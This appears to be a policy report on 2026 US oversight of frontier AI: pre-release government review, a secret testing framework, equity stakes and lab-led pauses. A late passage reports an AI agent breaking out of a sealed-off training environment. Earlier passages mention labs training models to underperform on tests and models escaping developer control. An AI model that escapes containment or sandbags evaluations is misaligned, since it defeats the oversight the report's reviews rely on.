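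Trump planned to sign that order on May 21 with technology executives present, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Under the draft, companies would have shared a model with the government for up to 90 days before release. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had spoken with Trump between the previous evening and that morning. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced models. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March, but Fortune (2026) credits him with successfully campaigning against the order at the last minute. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

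The industry was divided over the order. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported it and that the draft would not have created an official licensing regime. Musk's xAI had accepted government testing two weeks earlier, so he was presumably objecting to something other than testing itself.

The 90-day wait was probably the heaviest burden in the draft order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 and its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, 56 days later, on September 3. A lab that had to wait 90 days for each model would have fallen behind its own development schedule. Trump's final order cut the wait to 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* reports that this change did much to win over skeptics in the industry. Some in the industry also questioned what the Treasury Department knew about software flaws, but Treasury kept a leading role.

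### What the order asks of a lab

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to prepare a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." In the same period, they had to prepare a voluntary framework for dealing with the labs that build such models. They had to consult other officials on both.

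The director of the NSA makes the decisive judgment, after consulting the national cyber director, Trump's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order's wording is unclear about whether the director decides where the threshold lies, whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

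A participating lab asks the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the lab gives officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and keep the model secure. The lab and the government also choose "trusted partners" together, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the lab gives the model to its other trusted partners. News reports have often described them as a review before the model's public release, a mistake that Just Security pointed out. Suppose a lab planned to give a model to partners on October 1 and to everyone else on December 1. The government could have it from September 1, three months before the public. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model before the public does, and a lab and the government could agree never to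 release it widely.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This only prevents officials from using this part of the order as authority for a licensing system, although the White House has since cited the order as proof that labs need no permission. Another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law, including export controls, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days later did not violate the text of the order, though it may have gone against its spirit.

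CAISI does not appear in the order, although the Commerce Department takes part through NIST, which houses CAISI. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI still tested the next big model, although its staff, the government's most experienced civilian testers, had seemed to be losing that job to the NSA.

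### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before it was ready to release the model, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 he spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which reported these details, called the request the government's first preemptive one of this kind to an American AI company. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that any model of that caliber would get the same treatment.

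Labs had little idea at the time which officials they needed to satisfy. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework was unfinished and that each company was improvising its own way of keeping the government informed. The June 18 issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a worsening clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought Treasury had become too involved.

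OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for around 20 companies on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing only that the companies' participation "has been shared with the government."

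In the same post, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default," saying it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, people defending computer networks, and foreign partners. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI's published test results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules, but acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

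The restrictions ended on July 7. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after more testing by CAISI, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies. But OpenAI had said it received a green light, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026). Altman did not say what the "many changes" were. He approved of government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick" and expected it to go more smoothly next time.

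OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, after officials had seen it and selected partners had then received it. This was almost exactly the sequence Trump's order describes, even though the framework was still unfinished.

### The secret framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details, and that Trump's order doesn't require anyone to publish them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access. *A secret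 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly left out.

The most important leaked detail is that the framework exempts open-weight models. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico about the exemption, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption makes some sense. Open models are less capable than the best American closed ones, and many come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. It would also be difficult to limit a model to trusted partners when it is meant for anyone to download.

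But a review before release would be most useful for open models, because nobody can recall them afterward. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in five hours. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, thousands of people may have copies by then. The exemption is therefore reasonable only while open models stay well behind closed ones, and they have been catching up with older closed models within months. A lab could also use the exemption to avoid review, though this would be expensive because the lab would have to give its product away.

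Several groups have tried to get the rest of the framework published. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter to the White House from more than 25 organizations on the left and right. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon sent it 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, which revealed little except that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer took part in the discussions. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wondered whether the blank pages were the policy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the National Cyber Director's office refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement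 with the nonprofit.

Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, because labs could train models to do badly on them and attackers could learn what the government fears most. Those risks don't explain why officials should also hide the procedure. Outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether a lab that joins can also share an unreleased model with a foreign government, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute regularly tests American models before release.

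### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

GPT-6 Astra should have been an obvious candidate for review. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber risk, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI had demonstrated it to policymakers and regulators in Washington, according to *报道：OpenAI本周预览了AI模型Astra*, a Chinese news item from Wallstreetcn relaying a report by The Information.

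Public accounts of the September 3 release present the decisions as OpenAI's. The company delayed the model for more safety testing, then gave access first to organizations in its own Daybreak program and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also kept the strongest cyber tools for a small group of testers, Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. This limited early access again resembles the partner stage in Trump's order, but it is unclear whether officials had any part in choosing the organizations.

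Even less is known about how the government handled Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released by November. Officials probably saw it before release, given what Anthropic had promised them in June.

The lack of open conflict over these releases has at least two plausible explanations. The framework may be working as Altman hoped, with officials and labs settling their differences before launch. Or officials may have little control over a lab that makes its own arrangements to limit dangerous uses. Because the process is secret, observers would see much the same thing in either case, which is a serious drawback.

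### Is this licensing?

De facto licensing means that no law requires approval but labs do not release models without it. The fullest argument that the United States now has such a system is Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. After the export-control order against Anthropic made the threat clear, officials could get labs to comply just by asking.

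By June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached much the same conclusion. It complained that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get a license.

Some links in this argument are much better supported than others:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can force a model off the market | Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic | Documented, though its legality is doubtful |
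| OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked | OpenAI's own announcement | Documented |
| Officials approved each early customer | Axios reported it; OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the names | Probable |
| OpenAI waited for permission before the wide release | OpenAI spoke of a green light; the White House denies giving one | Disputed |
| OpenAI complied because it feared Anthropic's fate | The timing, and Kessler's warning in July | Inferred |
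| Labs cannot release later models without clearance | Little public evidence on GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 | Not shown |

Conner treats it as certain that OpenAI feared Anthropic's fate. Some evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI began working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the order against Anthropic, and Axios' source attributed the request to the model's capability. But OpenAI had not expected the government to approve its customers one by one. Officials demanded this two weeks after shutting down a competitor's best model, and OpenAI accepted within days while objecting in public. The threat of similar treatment probably affected how much OpenAI conceded, even if it would have shared the model anyway.

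#### Did the labs consent?

The White House responds that the labs take part willingly, and there is some truth to this. OpenAI supported the May draft and published its own policy paper on the day Trump signed the final order. One of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Just Security offers a less flattering explanation, which is that a process based on officials' discretion suits companies confident of their access to those officials. In its account, these companies help design rules that smaller competitors can't read, and they can present themselves as responsible partners of the government.

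A company that agrees to testing has not agreed to everything officials might ask for. OpenAI wanted evaluations, but it also got a list of approved customers, which it did not want. A company can also like a system overall and still be unable to leave it, as many firms do with their regulators.

#### Were the reviews short?

The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after the preview began. By comparison, the Food and Drug Administration usually takes most of a year to approve a new drug. Officials had already been looking at GPT-5.6 for a month before the preview, so the government was involved for about six weeks in total.

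Short delays also matter more in this industry than in most. Fable 5 was back on sale from July 1, so Anthropic had eight days when its main competitor's best model was still restricted. An official who could arrange a week's delay for one lab and not for another would have a valuable favor to trade. Conner worries that a president could hold up one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family has invested, or give one political party early access before an election. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but in a secret process it would be difficult to tell.

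#### Would the courts stop a real mandate?

If Trump ordered labs to get a license before releasing a model, judges would probably block him. Just Security argues that even a friendly Supreme Court would not approve a permit system for such a large industry without some basis in statute, and Trump's order cites no statute on AI.

This protects the labs against a formal rule but much less against a request. A judge needs a government action to strike down and a company willing to sue. The administration insists that it grants no permissions, and OpenAI chose to negotiate. The labs might have one argument against informal pressure, based on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. A lab that relied on this would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech and that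 an official's polite request was a threat. It would also still need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

On balance, the government came close to licensing GPT-5.6. Officials asked for a delay and influenced who got the model, and OpenAI made changes before the wide release. It is still unclear whether this was the start of a permanent system. Meta and SpaceX's AI business, the former xAI, both released updated models the same week as GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Those models may have been too weak at hacking to interest the NSA, so their release shows at most that the government was not holding back every model.

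### Bills in Congress and the midterm result

Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant it openly, for limited periods, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it shut down Fable 5. A grant from Congress would make the power more secure than it is now, because officials wouldn't have to stretch export law to use it. Labs would also know the rules and could challenge a bad decision.

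Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at parts of this. The FRONTIER Act deals largely with state rules, while the AI Kill Switch Act covers models that escape their developers' control, a danger that Trump's order doesn't address. Each bill has sponsors from both parties, but neither had become law by the end of November. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

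By then Democrats will control the House, but they will still find it hard to enact anything Trump opposes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A source told Axios in May that Trump "just hates regulation." He might accept a bill that gave him more explicit power over the labs, but Democrats would be least willing to pass that kind of bill without strict limits.

The new majority can do more about secrecy. Several senators have already written to the administration about the framework, but it can ignore letters. From January, Democratic committee chairs in the House will be able to issue subpoenas, hold hearings and question executives from the labs, some of which have read the document. The administration would probably resist, and members might learn about the classified tests only in closed sessions. But the procedural rules alone would settle much of the argument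 about licensing, since they should show whether a lab may release a covered model before officials have finished reviewing it.

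## Government ownership stakes and calls to nationalize

By December 2026 the federal government owned shares in Intel, could veto some of US Steel's decisions and had taken a cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China. It was not known to own a share of any AI lab, although President Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders had all raised the idea. A government might want a share of a company's profits, some influence over its decisions, or command of it, and the deals so far show that it can get one without getting all three.

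### What the government has acquired

In August 2025, Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake in the company. About $5.7 billion of that came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military.

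The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. Its only real leverage is a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrant discourages Intel from selling that majority because the new shares would dilute the other shareholders. The deal also canceled terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let the government reclaim money or share profits in some circumstances. On paper, the government may have had more influence over Intel as a grant provider than it has as a shareholder.

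Although the terms were mild, Trump got the shares after publicly calling on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to Chinese companies. After Tan met him in Washington, Trump said Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Intel warned investors that the government's stake might limit future transactions that would benefit them, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

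The government took revenue instead of shares from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. The two companies agreed in August 2025 to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In January 2026 the administration formalized a similar bargain for a more powerful class of chips, including Nvidia's H200. The Commerce Department made export licenses easier to get, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia therefore had to route its chips for China through the United States. The administration probably chose this arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

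The government got no votes or board seat at either company, but it did get a financial reason to approve sales it had previously banned. Matt Pottinger, who had advised Trump on Asia, told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track," according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia still had its licenses when it stopped the shipments in November 2026, a day after the government issued new export rules and a week after chief executive Jensen Huang resigned. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to both events. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the latest quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At 25 percent, that would have brought the Treasury about $600 million.

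The government has real influence over US Steel but no claim on its profits. In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company on condition that he receive a "golden share" that carries vetoes. According to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025), the president appoints one director, and US Steel needs his consent to move its headquarters, send production or jobs abroad, cut the investment Nippon promised, or close certain plants. In September 2025 the administration blocked a planned change at the company's plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to Fortune (2025).

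Trump personally controls these powers while he is president, but under any other president they pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, as PublicSource reported from the companies' securities filings. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that November, Trump (2025) named one Commerce official to exercise the vetoes and another to sit on the board.

The legal basis for the golden share is a section of the Defense Production Act on foreign takeovers. The committee that reviews foreign investment can act only when a deal involves a foreign investor, so Cooley and colleagues, writing for the law firm Weil, go too far when they warn that the committee could now "effectively nationalize" any American business with a plausible link to national security. AI labs may still be exposed because they raise a lot of money abroad, and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's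 largest investors. A golden share in a lab could cover the release of a model or the transfer of its weights.

The newest stakes are in quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to work on problems that ordinary computers handle badly. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* reports that on May 21, 2026, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine companies about $2 billion. IBM is due to get $1 billion for a new subsidiary, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $375 million. In return, NIST says, the department will take a "minority, non-controlling equity stake in each company," but Manufacturing Dive counted stakes in only seven, leaving out IBM and GlobalFoundries. A non-controlling stake would not give the government command of a company, but it could still carry ordinary votes. Commerce attached the same condition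 to another round of research awards in July.

| Company | Price | Votes | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent | With the board, with limited exceptions | None |
| Nvidia and AMD | No purchase; the government took 15 percent of some China sales, then a 25 percent tariff | None | None |
| US Steel | No investment; a condition of approving the takeover | Veto over a list of decisions | One |
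| Nine quantum companies | About $2 billion in planned funding | Minority stakes without control | Depends on the final contracts |

### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Later that month he promised a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public." According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported a public stake and preferred "pre-distribution," or giving people a share of the companies, over handing out cash. Trump did not say how large the stakes should be or whether they would carry voting rights.

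OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares to such a fund. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the Financial Times reported in early July on a more definite version, in which Sam Altman suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent. If every lab gave the same proportion, OpenAI's donation would not give its competitors an advantage.

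Anthropic was less enthusiastic, though it isn't against public ownership in principle. It had suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI" as one possible response to economic disruption. Officials reportedly held early talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Tech Times described Anthropic as sitting out the donation plan. A company can consistently favor a national fund and decline to donate its shares, since the fund could buy shares on the market. Lutnick's export-control letter reached Anthropic a week after Trump's remarks. Although the timing looks suspicious, nothing public connects the letter to the talks about shares, and the quarrel over Mythos explains it well enough.

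As of early December 2026, none of these ideas was publicly known to have produced a government stake in a lab. The government also still had no sovereign wealth fund to hold the shares. Trump had ordered plans for one in February 2025, before AI stakes were under discussion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an executive order cannot create the fund, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The lack of a fund probably would not prevent the government from taking a stake, because the Commerce Department already holds the Intel shares without one.

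### What 5 percent of a lab would buy

OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for stock market listings in June, amid talk of valuations of $1 trillion each. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake in one lab would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund paid out 5 percent of its value every year, each person would get about $7 a year from that lab. Norway's oil fund, often cited as the model, holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026).

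A shareholder with 5 percent cannot block anything alone. If a lab's merger needed approval from a majority of all shares and the government voted its 5 percent against it, the merger would still pass with support from slightly more than 52.6 percent of the remaining shares (50 ÷ 95). The government could tip a very close vote, but not if it were a passive holder on Intel's terms, because it would then have to vote with the board.

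Shareholders never vote on most of the decisions that matter for AI. Managers decide what to train, when to release it and whether to accept a Pentagon contract, and the board supervises them. Ordinary shareholders also have less say than usual over the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic chooses a majority of its directors.

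Both labs are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. Shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares have an unusual right to sue directors who fail to do so, and a government with 5 percent would qualify unless it signed that right away. A suit might embarrass a lab or change its behavior later, but it would be a slow way to stop a model, whereas Lutnick stopped two Anthropic models in one evening in June 2026 without owning any shares in the company.

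### Bernie Sanders's plan for half of every large AI company

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, introduced a much more ambitious bill on June 18. It would require large AI companies to hand over 50 percent of their stock as a one-time tax. According to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, AI data centers, other computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and would be due 90 days after the bill became law. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have to split off its AI operations, so that the public got half of those and none of the rest.

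A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. One seat would go to labor and others to experts in AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people," according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. An earlier outline also gave the government equal representation on each company's board, according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*.

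With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any resolution that needs a majority. It could not pass one alone, but other shareholders rarely vote as a bloc, so it would usually get its way. It could replace directors who released a model against its wishes. Sanders's plan would therefore give the public control of the labs in most practical respects, through a body that the president could not simply give orders to.

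Sanders also promises money from the fund. His office values it at $7 trillion, so paying out 5 percent a year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. But the labs spend heavily and pay no dividends, so the fund would have to raise much of the cash by selling shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings in the first year, its stake in each company would drop from 50 to 47.5 percent, and it would lose its guaranteed veto. Paying out that much every year would gradually undo the control that is the bill's other purpose.

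The bill would also face a constitutional challenge. Its drafters call it an excise tax. Opponents would surely argue that it is a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population, or a seizure without payment. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the House from January, but Sanders would have to introduce a new version, and Trump could veto it.

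### Calls for full nationalization

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. Their paper *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, posted in August 2026, argues that this could well happen. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse, so a company can be useful to hundreds of millions of people and still fail to make money.

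Under their plan, the research side of each lab would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centers would operate like water or electric utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Publicly owned models could be more transparent, carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data. The country would also stop paying for several companies to train nearly identical models. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

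The condition had not been met by December. OpenAI and Anthropic had large and fast-growing revenue, though this does not mean they were profitable, and AI stocks fell sharply that autumn. The salaries are a more awkward problem, because a lab is worth little without its researchers and any surviving private lab would be hiring. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who want more money can leave. Their plan also relies on Congress to supervise the new agencies well. They say less about what would stop a president from using a government-owned model against opponents, whereas a private lab can at least refuse to help.

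In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and says the public should take it without paying them or waiting for a market crash. He first published the piece at the end of October as a column for the news site Zeteo. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman argues that if the people building a technology believe that, whether to keep building it is a question of sovereignty that belongs to the public.

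Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a product in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal. His broader point is harder to dismiss, because a company did help propose the threshold.

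His argument has a serious legal problem. He says the government could use the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer lets it requisition property. Even if Congress passed a new law allowing this, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation. At the valuations discussed in June, that could be about $2 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

| Proposal | Share of profits | Influence over decisions | Command |
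|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5 percent from each lab | Yes, a small one | Almost none if passive | No |
| Trump's stakes | Yes | Depends on terms he has not given | No sign of it |
| Bernie Sanders's 50 percent | Yes | Yes, including vetoes | In practice, mostly |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | The public would get the service and bear the losses | Yes | Yes, if the market fails first |
| Ackerman's confiscation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

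### The case against public ownership

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, Adam Thierer rejects every row of that table. He argues that hard and soft nationalization both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, competition shows which ideas work by letting many companies try and most of them fail. Once the government is an owner, he argues, officials have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and they have neither the knowledge nor the incentives to do it well. Thierer would rather address lost jobs and unequal wealth with broad taxes, and safety with rules that apply to everyone.

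This argument is persuasive against plans that would have the government direct the labs' work, since a single public lab might never have tried some of the approaches that competing labs did. It is weaker against a passive 5 percent stake, which would leave all technical decisions with the companies. Thierer could answer that a government seldom stays passive for long. Granite City gives him some support, although US Steel's golden share was never meant to be passive. At Intel, the terms of the government's stake have so far kept officials off the board.

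Even a small stake would create a conflict of interest. DeHaven observes that the government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and he doubts that it can stay neutral while owning part of them. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same problem. If the government held $50 billion of OpenAI stock, officials would lose money for taxpayers whenever they delayed an OpenAI model. If it held shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, delaying an Anthropic model might also make the government's shares more valuable. Altman's version reduces this second danger by including every leading lab, but the government would then profit from the whole industry and have more reason to be lenient with all of it.

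### Are the labs buying protection?

Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may see offers to give away billions of dollars in stock as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned shares would have a reason to rescue a failing lab. OpenAI's critics feared roughly that kind of rescue in 2025, when its finance chief mentioned a federal backstop.

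The chip deals make the suspicion reasonable, because Nvidia and AMD gave the government part of their revenue and it let them sell chips to China that it had previously blocked. The only evidence of a similar trade by OpenAI is the timing. The report of the 5 percent talks came out on July 2, while officials were still restricting who could use GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund before those restrictions began, so they cannot have been the original motive. The company may also believe what it says about spreading the gains from AI, even if it is acting partly out of self-interest.

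Any protection a lab gained by giving the government shares might be temporary. Nvidia's arrangement for the H200 lasted about ten months, and a later administration could keep the shares and regulate the lab anyway. A stock market listing would add a further difficulty, because directors would have to justify giving away a 5 percent stake worth $50 billion to the other shareholders. They could not comfortably state in writing that they expected better treatment from the government in return.

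## What the AI labs still decide for themselves

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No public evidence shows that a government body requested, reviewed or approved the delay. Officials had restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI that June, but only after the companies had built them.

### Anthropic's delay and two smaller pauses

Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Anthropic moved it from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*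 (2026), Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

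The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

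The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since the company's other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are rough outputs of a speculative model, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

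Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9 percent higher that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but a decision is weaker evidence of a company's independence if it does the company little harm.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

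### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a sealed-off training environment. That pause, too, was apparently the company's own decision.

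OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and lower is better for both.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model only after pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code through rewards for good results. A lab could therefore stay under the limit and still make its model far more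 capable. Kaplan also thought that labs could game the measure and that the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

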